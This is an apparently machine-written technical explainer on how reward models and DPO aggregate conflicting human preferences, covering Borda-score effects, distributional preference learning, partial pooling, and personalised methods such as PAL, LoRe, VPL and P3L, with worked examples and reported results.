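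The problem remains if developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO also raises the probability of replies in the order of their Borda scores. Using 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, they estimated how much each political group liked every possible answer, then calculated Borda scores as if people had compared the answers in pairs. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer came up in the comparisons could alter the ranking, and for 136 it could alter the winner. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough. These are calculations from survey answers rather than tests of a trained model, and some of the reversals may involve answers with nearly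 equal scores.

### When the order matches average utility

Pooled scores can do better than the grant example suggests. Each person's utility for an option is the option's average utility plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. The proof also requires a mild technical condition, which bell-shaped and uniform distributions meet. Under these conditions, an option with a higher average is more likely to beat any given rival, so its Borda score is also higher.

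The grant example breaks the condition. The deviations for the grant reply are +8.8 for a fifth of the students and −2.2 for the rest, while a reply that leaves everyone at 0 has no deviations. Steady tastes also break the condition, because someone who likes one brief reply will probably like other brief replies, so the deviations are not independent. The fitted order may still be right in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

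One might expect the order to be right whenever majorities side with the option that has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample:

- A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%.
- B is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who gains from A, and 1 to the other 10%.
- C is worth 2 to everybody.

The averages for A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer A to both B and C. But the reward model ranks B first, because B wins 65% of its comparisons on average (40% against A and 90% against C), while A wins 60%.

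The reason is that an option's Borda score is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A gain of 10 counts the same as a gain of 1 if both lift the option past the same rivals. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

### What comparisons can't reveal

No algorithm can always tell from comparisons alone which of two replies is better on average. Suppose half of a population gains 3 from getting reply A instead of reply B, and the other half loses 1, for an average of +1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average of −1. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, both populations split 50–50. An algorithm that receives only the comparisons must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however much data it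 has.

This example has raters who never err. Errors carry some information about strength, since people make fewer of them when more is at stake, so one might hope that noisy answers would reveal the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that they don't if the answers are anonymous. Their result covers the Bradley–Terry model and any other model in which the chance of choosing an option varies continuously with its utility. (A method can still come close to the best average, and researchers have worked out worst-case limits on the loss.)

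### What a developer would need to know about the raters

Shirali and colleagues sort people into types, each with its own utilities, and aim for the average over types. They defend this choice on the grounds that comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Adding 10 to all of one type's utilities therefore doesn't change any prediction about its choices. It could change which option is best for the worst-off type, but it can't change how the options rank by average utility. Under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only way of combining utilities that has this property.

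The argument does not show that utilities are comparable between types of rater. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of a type's estimated utilities depends on how consistently its members answer. A type whose members care a great deal but answer carelessly would therefore have small estimated utilities and little influence on the average.

A modest improvement needs only a record of which answers came from the same person. If two answers are linked in this way, a developer can estimate how much the utility gap between two options varies across people. The formula is

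variance ≈ [P(one person picks A twice) − P(A)²] / σ′(d)²,

where d is the average utility gap and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The term in square brackets is half the gap between raters' agreement with themselves and their agreement with one another. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on linked answers to different questions can predict how often one person would repeat a choice. DPO can then use the variance to correct its estimate of average utility.

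The correction is approximate. In a crowd where 60% lean towards A, 40% lean towards B, and everyone picks against their own leaning one time in ten, the formula gives a variance of 2.7, while the true value under the Bradley–Terry model is 4.6. This may help explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results in a simulation when they made the correction stronger than their theory recommends. In that simulation, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between three types, while the corrected version favoured two other regions with higher average utility.

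Shirali and colleagues show that the average can be recovered exactly if one person of every type answers each question and only the questions on which all types agree are kept. For a panel of one low-income student and four richer ones, with the utilities from the grant example and Bradley–Terry errors, the odds that a unanimous panel favours the grant reply are exp(10 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1) = exp(6), or about 403 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 6, and dividing by five gives 1.2, the true average.

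This works because the richer students sometimes choose the grant reply by mistake, while the low-income student almost never rejects it. But it discards almost all the questions, since the panel agrees on only about one in 190. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such answers must discard every question on which the types disagree if it is to be sure of finding the best policy. To use all the answers, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the average to relabel the data. That takes more computing and requires knowing each rater's type.

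They tested the unanimous-answer method on a language model with three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length text. Reward models agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test comparisons, up from 89.6% with ordinary pooling. DPO's agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. For each pair of replies, the researchers drew new answers from the three types until all the answers matched. A developer with real raters would have to pay for every failed attempt.

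*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes other researchers' finding that two comparisons per person can be enough in principle to reveal the whole distribution of types, if people's utilities have a suitably simple structure.

### A reason to misreport

Because the Borda rule counts wins over every rival, raters can help their favourite by ranking its closest competitor lower than they really would. In the example with five raters, B has a Borda score of 0.7 and A has 0.6. Suppose two of the three raters who rank the replies A, B, C now falsely say they prefer C to B. B's win rate against C falls from 100% to 60%, which lowers its Borda score to 0.5, so A wins with its unchanged score of 0.6.

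Switching to another aggregation rule may not remove the temptation to misreport preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example for a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. Reply A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while reply B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. If both raters are honest, the method picks A. If the first rater answers as though A were nearly worthless, the method picks B, and that rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

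Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. They report no case of raters acting on it, and it is unclear how much the incentive matters in practice. A contractor who judges a few hundred of many thousands of comparisons has little influence and probably little interest in the outcome. An organised group of users who rate a public chatbot could have more influence and more interest in the outcome.

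### Giving each reply a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. In distributional preference learning, the model gives each reply a whole distribution of utilities instead of one number. One version describes the distribution by a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Its penalty for a comparison in which a rater chose a over b is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

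where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model expects a to win 76% of the time. Raising one of the standard deviations to 3 lowers this to 62%. Another version, called categorical, divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores and so can represent two separate camps.

The model can learn a spread of scores for a reply because raters compare it with many different replies. Suppose a reply wins about half its comparisons with excellent replies and about half with terrible ones. A wide distribution of scores fits both results, which no single score can do.

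To summarise how much hidden context matters in a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a reply's distribution).

A value of 1 means the replies account for all the variation in utility, and lower values mean hidden context accounts for more of it.

They tried this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a clearly lower r² for the combined data, but they gave different values for the same data, so a single r² means little without something to compare it with.

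A developer can also use the distributions to score replies cautiously, by taking the 1% quantile instead of the mean. This is the score that a reply exceeds in 99% of contexts. A reply that is very helpful but also harmful may have a high mean but a wide spread, and therefore a low 1% quantile. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe reply and one harmful one.

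| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
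| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model scored the harmful reply higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring, since both new models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used their mean scores.

The experiment was partly artificial. In the original data, the harmlessness raters had mostly seen provocative prompts, so a model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The hidden context was therefore which of two conflicting sets of instructions applied, so the results don't show how well the method detects differences between people. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

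Distributional preference learning is limited as a way to find disagreement among raters. Shirali and colleagues later proved that a broad class of fitting methods, including most of those used in practice, cannot reliably estimate from anonymous answers how much the utility gap between two replies varies from person to person. Distributional preference learning gets its estimates by assuming a shape for each distribution and treating the utilities of two replies as independent. Careless answers can widen these distributions, as can opposed tastes. The method also can't distinguish a town evenly divided over its posters from one where nobody cares about them, because every comparison is a tie in both.

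Caution can also hurt a minority. In the grant example, mentioning the grant scores −1 for most students, so its 1% quantile is −1, while the quantile for leaving it out is 0. A cautious reward model would therefore still favour leaving it out. Caution protects people from replies that some of them find harmful, but it doesn't help people who badly need a reply that others find slightly annoying.

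### Scores computed from features

The Borda theorem assumes that each reply's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. This can break the Borda rule's guarantee that if every rater prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply ranks higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank the preferred reply lower.

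A simplified example is a model that scores replies by length alone. If raters usually prefer longer replies, the model will score a 110-word reply above a 100-word one even when every rater rejects the longer reply because it contains an error. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another way to fit linear rewards that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit. This method also accepts data that contain Condorcet cycles, but still produces a single ranking.

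Richer features let a reward model distinguish more replies, but they can't make contradictory majorities consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of three replies in a cycle, where each beats the next two-thirds of the time. If the features can't distinguish the first reply from the third, the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. If the features distinguish all three, the model still fails, because the difference in score between two replies has to equal the log odds that one beats the other. Differences in score add up to zero around any loop, but the log odds here add up to 3 log 2.

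Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable loss is exactly the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from distinctions that the features don't fully capture, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the features became richer.

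The researchers conclude that features can be too rich as well as too poor, and in their tests the total loss was often lowest in between. But richer features can't raise the total loss if the fitting is perfect and nothing else restricts the model, because the model can always give the extra distinctions no weight. In the example with three replies, both kinds of features lead to the same total loss because the best prediction is 50% for every pair in either case. Where the total did rise, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. The proof does show that as features improve, disagreement makes up a growing share of the remaining loss.

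A small agreement cost, like a small cyclic part in HodgeRank, does not prove consensus. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce the pooled choices exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. Inattentive raters who fall back on a default, such as a general preference for longer replies, may meet this condition. The scores can then fit perfectly while measuring the default instead of what the raters would prefer on reflection.

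Some developers train a model to predict the winner of each pair directly instead of scoring each reply. Such a model can represent cycles, but it may need more data, because ten replies form 45 pairs to learn instead of ten scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyses a case in which a single set of scores does exist. In that case, a reward model can combine all the comparisons that involve a reply, while an unrestricted pairwise model can learn about each pair only from comparisons of that pair.

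### Changing who the raters are

If a reward model learns a mixture of its raters' preferences, a different panel should produce a different chatbot. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person used a five-point scale to rate five replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

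The paper reports that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a reply at least a certain toxicity rating. If half of women gave a reply that rating or higher, about 45% of men would. Conservatives rated the replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. People within a group also disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of only 0.38 among women and the same among men.

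Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from each group in a comparison, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a scale of 100, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points compared with conservatives' ratings, and training on white participants' ratings raised it by 4.6 points compared with Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant but modest, since training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training.

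What the researchers did with conflicting ratings made a bigger difference than who supplied them:

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 22.9 |
| Take the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. The table fits that view, but the results have other possible explanations. Each reply had about three raters, so keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many ratings as keeping one per reply. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the replies. Averaging and taking the majority rating both leave one rating per reply, so comparing them is fairer, and averaging did much better. But averaging also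 cancels random error, so it would probably help even if all raters had the same standards.

A model can become less toxic without matching its raters' preferences any better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, which Ali and colleagues had checked against two experts' judgments of 50 replies. It rated the models trained on Black participants' ratings as less emotionally aware, but Black participants had judged emotional awareness differently. They might have preferred the models trained on their own ratings, but Ali and colleagues would have had to ask them to find out.

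## How can a model represent raters who differ?

Ali and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's ratings. Training a separate model for each person is harder because few people answer enough questions. Half of PRISM's raters made 19 comparisons or fewer. In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), for example, a language model describes each reply with 4,096 numbers, so even a simple personal model would need 4,096 weights, too many to estimate from 19 comparisons.

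Practical models describe each rater's preferences with a small part that varies from rater to rater and a remainder estimated from everyone's answers. Letting more vary allows a model to describe more kinds of people, but requires more answers from each person.

### How much weight to give one person's answers

Suppose each person has a number that measures how much they prefer warm photographs to cool ones. Across the population, this number has a known mean and a variance of 1. A person rates n pairs of photographs, and each answer equals their number plus a random error with a variance of 4.

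One way to estimate the number is to ignore the person's answers and use the population mean, which gives an average squared error of 1. Another is to average the person's own n answers, which gives an average squared error of 4/n. The population mean is more accurate with fewer than four answers, the two methods tie at four, and the person's own average is more accurate after that.

A mix of the two beats both:

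estimate = w × (person's average) + (1 − w) × (population mean).

Suppose a model estimates a rater's preference by giving weight w to the average of that rater's n ratings and weight 1 − w to the crowd average. If the noise in each rating has variance 4 and raters' true preferences vary around the crowd average with variance 1, the estimate's expected squared error is w² × 4/n + (1 − w)². This error is smallest when w = n/(n + 4), where it equals 4/(n + 4). Statisticians call this kind of weighting partial pooling.

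| Answers from the person | Error of population mean | Error of person's average | Weight w | Error of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

With four answers from a person, mixing the population mean with that person's average halves the error to 0.5. This works because the population mean is wrong when the person is unusual, which is unrelated to the mistakes in the answers that make the person's average inaccurate.

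The calculation assumes that the population mean is known, which is nearly true for a large crowd. If 1,000 raters give four answers each, the squared error of the estimated mean is about 0.002. The variances of taste and error are harder to estimate. If each rater answers only once, the total variance is 5, but there is no way to tell how much comes from taste and how much from error.

Partial pooling is best on average, but not for everyone. For a person who is 3 units from the mean and gives four answers, the partially pooled estimate has a squared error of 2.5, while the person's own average has an error of 1. If tastes follow a bell curve, their own average would be more accurate for about 8% of people, those more than 1.73 units from the mean.

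A developer who knows a person's age or country can use the mean of that person's group instead of the population mean. If groups account for 10% of the variance between people, this lowers the error from 1 to 0.9 for someone who hasn't answered anything. After four answers, it lowers the error only from 0.50 to 0.47.

### A common ranking with exceptions

Xu and colleagues start with one ranking for everybody and add exceptions. In the Bradley–Terry version of their model, the chance that rater u picks option i, shown on the left, over option j is the logistic function of

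[s(i) + d(u, i)] − [s(j) + d(u, j)] + b(u).

Here s is the common score, d is the rater's personal deviation from it, and b is position bias, the rater's tendency to click on one side regardless of what appears there. Xu and colleagues assume that most raters' deviations and biases are exactly zero. Partial pooling instead gives every rater a small deviation.

The deviations can describe a rater who agrees with the crowd about sharpness but disagrees about warmth. Reliability weights can't describe such a rater. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019), for example, gives each rater an accuracy that can stretch, shrink or reverse the common scale but can't reorder just part of it.

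The fitting procedure starts with every rater's deviation at zero. At each step, it slightly improves the common scores and adds up, for each rater, the evidence that a personal deviation would improve the fit. A rater's deviation stays at zero until this total crosses a threshold, so the raters who disagree most with the common ranking tend to get their own rankings first. If the procedure ran long enough, every rater would have a personal ranking, much of it fitted to random errors. Xu and colleagues therefore set some comparisons aside and stop when the model predicts those best.

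The evidence that a rater differs from the others depends on how many answers they give as well as on how unusual those answers are. In one dataset, 340 people made 8,823 comparisons between 261 universities, choosing the one they would rather attend. One version of the model gave only nine people their own ranking. The other 331 may still have disagreed, since about 26 comparisons each is far too few to reveal a personal ranking of 261 universities.

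Xu and colleagues also applied the model to groups, using 420 people's ratings of 100 films from the website MovieLens. They described each film by its genres, so a group's deviation is a set of adjustments to how much drama, comedy and other genres appeal to it. Of 21 occupational groups, farmers, artists and tradespeople departed from the common ranking first, while homemakers, writers and the self-employed departed last. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the site's main users include homemakers, writers and unemployed people, who have more free time. But a group that supplied little data could also depart late, whatever its tastes. The average group had only 20 members, so a few unusual people may explain why the farmers departed early.

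The position-bias term matters because some raters click on the same side almost every time. In a dataset on image quality, one person clicked on the left image all 96 times. Xu and colleagues checked the platform and found that it selected the left button by default, so lazy raters could accept it. A version of the model that treats each answer as a number, +1 or −1, partly captured this behaviour as personal taste. Of the first ten people it gave personal rankings, nine had clicked on one side almost every time. The Bradley–Terry version avoided this mistake because a large enough position bias makes a left click almost certain for every pair, which explains the answers without any personal taste.

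This kind of model suits a crowd that mostly agrees. If 60% of raters like warm photographs and 40% like cool ones, the common ranking will tend to follow the majority, and the model has to treat the other 40% as exceptions. If everyone's taste differs a little, as with paintings, the model may set many real differences to zero.

### A few types of people

A mixture model treats the two camps equally. It assumes that the population contains K types of people, and that everyone of the same type has the same utilities. If type k makes up a share π(k) of the population and has utilities u(k, ·), the chance that a random rater prefers A to B is

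the sum over types of π(k) × logistic(u(k, A) − u(k, B)).

The model has to estimate each type's share of the raters, each type's utilities, and the probability that each rater belongs to each type. The usual procedure, like Dawid and Skene's, alternates between estimating the raters' types and estimating each type's utilities.

A few answers can be enough to infer a new rater's taste. Suppose that 60% of people prefer vivid photographs, 40% prefer muted ones, and everyone follows their own taste nine times out of ten. Before any answers, the odds that a new rater prefers vivid photographs are 1.5 to 1. If the rater chooses a vivid photograph, the odds are multiplied by 9, which raises the probability from 60% to 93%. A second vivid choice would raise it to 99%, while a muted second choice would return it to 60%.

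If people fall into distinct types, a mixture model can be much more accurate than partial pooling. Suppose that half the population is 1 unit above the mean and half is 1 unit below, so the variance is still 1. With 16 answers per person, partial pooling has a squared error of 0.20, while a mixture model with these two types built in has an error of about 0.07 (assuming bell-shaped errors in the answers). With four answers, the advantage is small, 0.45 against 0.50, because four answers often aren't enough to identify a person's type.

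Usually nobody knows how many types of rater there are. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, simulated raters with distinct interests, such as art, literature or mathematics, who said whether they agreed with various statements. Given enough answers, their model's accuracy approached 100% as the number of types in the model approached the true number. Real people may not fall into such distinct types. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of five countries, the distribution of people's value scores had a single peak. A mixture model would still divide that distribution into types, and people near a boundary would fit two types about equally well.

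### Shared dimensions and personal weights

PAL can also describe people who fall between types. It builds on the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced. Each option is a point in space, each person has a favourite point a, and people tend to prefer the option that is closer to their favourite:

P(A over B) = h(|x(B) − a|² − |x(A) − a|²),

where x(A) and x(B) are the positions of the options, and h is a rising function such as the logistic. The brightness slider was a one-dimensional example.

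In PAL, a person's favourite point is a weighted average of K prototypes:

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. A small neural network first transforms the options' positions so that distances in the new space match people's preferences. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and everyone's weights together. When a new person arrives, the network and the prototypes stay fixed, and the model has to estimate only that person's K weights.

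LoRe, which stands for low-rank reward modelling, mixes utility functions instead of favourite points:

utility of a reply to person i = w(i, 1) × R₁(reply) + … + w(i, B) × R_B(reply).

Each R is a scoring function that everybody shares, but each person has their own weights. Suppose one function measures concision and the other warmth. Reply A scores 2 for concision and 0 for warmth, and reply B scores 0 for concision and 1 for warmth. For a person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's weighted total is 1.6 and B's is 0.2, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A an 80% chance of winning. For a person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the totals are 0.4 and 0.8, and A's chance is 40%.

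With five shared functions, each a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that describe a reply, the model has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 shared weights to learn from the crowd's answers. A new person adds five personal weights, and since these add up to 1, only four have to be estimated.

A model can make better use of a person's few answers when topics are related, because answers on one topic help predict preferences on another. Suppose a person gives two answers on each of ten topics, with the same variances as before. If the model treats the topics separately, partial pooling has a squared error of 4/(2 + 4) = 0.67 per topic. If one underlying taste determines the person's preferences on all ten topics, the model can use all 20 answers to estimate it, and the error falls to 4/(20 + 4) = 0.17. If the topics are unrelated but the model uses a single taste, its error is 1.04, slightly worse than ignoring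 the person's answers.

The ideal-point model is closely related to LoRe. Multiplying out −|x − a|² gives

−|x|² + 2a·x − |a|².

The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect choices. The rest is a score that everyone shares, −|x|², plus the option's coordinates multiplied by personal weights, 2a.

Mixing favourites still differs from mixing utilities, as in the coffee example. If one person likes coffee both hot and iced, PAL may represent that person as liking it lukewarm, unless the neural network has rearranged the space. A mix of utility functions can keep separate peaks for hot and iced coffee.

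Both methods have limits:

- Because the weights can't be negative, a person can't dislike a quality unless another prototype or shared function favours its opposite.
- The dimensions don't come with names, and different sets can sometimes produce the same predictions, so it is risky to label one "warmth" after looking at a few examples.
- More dimensions require more answers from each person. When Chen and colleagues simulated raters who differed, using several prototypes raised accuracy by 7% if each rater gave enough answers, but could lower it if they gave too few.

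Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,000 simulated newcomers, each of whom supplied nine comparisons. LoRe predicted 93.3% of their other choices in the most varied population, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model and 86.5% for PAL. But the researchers had created these people by giving them weights on ten existing reward models. LoRe's central assumption was therefore true by construction. (On real people's judgements of summaries, PAL did about equally well with one, five or ten prototypes.)

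### Why it helps if raters differ from one another

A model can learn separate dimensions of preference, such as concision and warmth, only if its raters weigh them differently. If all the raters give the two equal weight, their choices depend only on the sum of each reply's two scores, so the model can learn the sum but not the individual scores. The sum is enough to predict what these raters will prefer, but not what a new rater who cares only about warmth will prefer.

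If one rater has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and another has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, their utilities separate the two qualities. A reply worth 1.0 to the first rater and 0.4 to the second must score 1.2 for concision and 0.2 for warmth. (In practice, the model also has to estimate the weights, so it may recover the two dimensions in some other combination. It can still predict the newcomer's choices.)

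Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to state exactly how much diversity among users a model needs. Users' weights must together cover every dimension that could change which reply is best for somebody. Kang measures success by regret, the utility users lose when the system gives them the reply it ranks highest instead of the one that is actually best for them. If the condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, Kang concludes, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to 1,000,000 would double this lower limit.

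The second conclusion is doubtful. Kang also assumes that each user's best reply beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is closed and bounded. Under these assumptions, two models that fit all the users' choices almost equally well must give them nearly the same utilities, and therefore recommend the same replies. The diversity condition then seems to hold automatically. Kang's theorem about learning from data collected in advance gives a fast rate under the same assumptions without requiring diversity. So the theorems don't seem to show that a lack of diversity harms the users who supplied the data. The case for diversity is stronger for new users, whose tastes may depend on dimensions that the existing users never revealed.

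Kang's simulation doesn't resolve this, because its users were diverse and Kang reports no run with similar users for comparison. The simulation had ten users and ten dimensions and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. The learner made most of its mistakes early, as the theory predicts.

### Inferring a person's position from a few choices

PAL and LoRe have to fit weights for each new person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which replaces this fitting with a trained neural network, the encoder. The encoder takes several of a person's comparisons and estimates the person's position z, a list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, takes z and a reply and produces a score r(reply, z). The difference between two replies'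 scores then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

VPL is more flexible than LoRe because its score doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so z can affect the score in more complicated ways. For instance, VPL could represent a person who likes jokes in casual conversations but not in medical advice.

The encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution for each coordinate of z, because a few choices leave a person's position uncertain. Training maximises

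average log probability of the person's choices − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard bell curve. For one coordinate with mean μ and variance v,

KL = ½(μ² + v − 1 − log v).

A mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.60, before multiplying by β. A mean of 0 and a variance of 1 give no penalty. The penalty discourages the encoder from making strong inferences from a few answers, much as partial pooling pulls estimates towards the population mean.

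VPL needs several comparisons from the same person, but no other information about them, such as their name or age. Its measure of uncertainty lets a system ask a new user the questions that would reveal most about their preferences. Distributional preference learning doesn't need to know which answers came from the same person, but it can't predict what a particular person will like.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of utility, so the decoder may give some people much larger scores than others. This causes trouble when a developer trains one AI system to serve everyone. To address this, Poddar and colleagues train a model to predict which of two options wins and use its predictions to keep the scores within bounds.

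### When the model ignores the person

VPL can also stop using z, a failure called posterior collapse. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder sometimes gives everyone the same position. The decoder then predicts the same choices for everybody, as a pooled reward model would.

Kim and Kim tested VPL on simulated raters. In one dataset, the raters disagreed about whether a description of a dog or a cat was better. In the others, each rater judged replies to varied prompts by one of two or four criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty, using scores from GPT-4. These are the percentages of choices that each model predicted correctly, using a language model with 3 billion parameters:

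| | Pooled model | VPL | Kim and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Two criteria | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Four criteria | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |

With four criteria, VPL collapsed at all three values of β that Kim and Kim tried. The penalty, which is zero when the encoder ignores the person, is probably not the whole explanation, because the smallest β was only 0.0000003. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder summarises complicated preferences about text poorly, and that the decoder can already predict many choices from the replies alone, so using z improves its predictions little. A more powerful decoder may make this worse. With a model of 8 billion parameters, VPL's accuracy on dogs and cats fell to 75%.

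A model can avoid collapse and still gain little accuracy from z. With two criteria, 88% of the coordinates of z varied from rater to rater, but VPL was barely more accurate than the pooled model. Developers should therefore check that z improves predictions as well as that it varies.

Kim and Kim test for collapse by reversing all of a rater's choices and running the encoder again. If the estimated position stays the same, the encoder is ignoring the choices. When VPL worked, the reversed choices produced roughly the opposite position, with each coordinate's mean changing sign and its variance staying the same. Their method trains the encoder to behave this way. It also changes the shape of the distributions and lets the decoder rely less on z when a person's preferences are unclear. The method avoided collapse in every setting they tested.

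An encoder may also make poor use of extra answers. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's predictions for newcomers hardly improved as the newcomers supplied more comparisons, while LoRe's improved steadily. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the encoder only for a first guess at a person's position. It then holds the decoder fixed and adjusts that position in 100 small steps to fit the person's answers better. *VISTA* also adopts Kim and Kim's reversed choices to prevent collapse.

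### When nobody knows who answered

All these methods need data that links answers from the same person, or at least the same group, but the data doesn't have to identify the people. Without those links, a divided crowd can look the same as an indifferent one, as in the vote on the posters.

Strong assumptions can sometimes make up for not knowing which answers came from the same person. Suppose there are exactly two types of people, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. With three options, there are five unknowns: the share of one type, and two differences in utility for each type. Anonymous answers supply only three numbers, one for each pair of options, so many different mixtures fit equally well. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs, so the data might determine the answer. But this relies heavily on the assumption of exactly two types, and Jin and colleagues warn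 that mixtures which ignore who gave each answer may suffer from the usual problems of mixture models. Even with a correct mixture, a new person would have to answer some questions before we could tell which type they belong to.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, use anonymous answers to prepare for that new person. Their method, P3L, works with recordings of simulated robots and vehicles:

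1. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, without using anyone's preferences.
2. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the chosen one's.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for summarising data, finds the directions in which these differences vary most.
4. A new user compares some recordings. The method gives more weight to directions that would have predicted the user's answers, and combines them into a personal reward function.

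The crowd's disagreements affect the directions PCA finds less than the description suggests. Reversing an answer only changes the sign of a difference, and PCA depends on squares and products of differences, which stay the same when the sign changes. The answers can affect the directions only through the average difference, which reflects the crowd's pooled preference and which PCA normally subtracts first. The directions therefore mainly describe how the recordings differ from one another, and information about individual taste comes from the new user.

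This approach can still be useful if the recordings differ mainly in ways that people care about, because a few directions will then cover most tastes and the new user won't need to answer many questions. It would work less well if people cared about something small, such as one offensive word in a long reply, because PCA would probably miss it.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated users, each of whom cared about one objective. In a simulated kitchen, for example, one user wanted the robot to open the microwave and another wanted it to move the kettle. They compared the anonymous method with a version that knew which rater gave each answer:

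| Possible tasks | Choices predicted, anonymous | Choices predicted, raters known | Robot succeeded, anonymous | Robot succeeded, raters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 83% | 84% | 24% | 80% |
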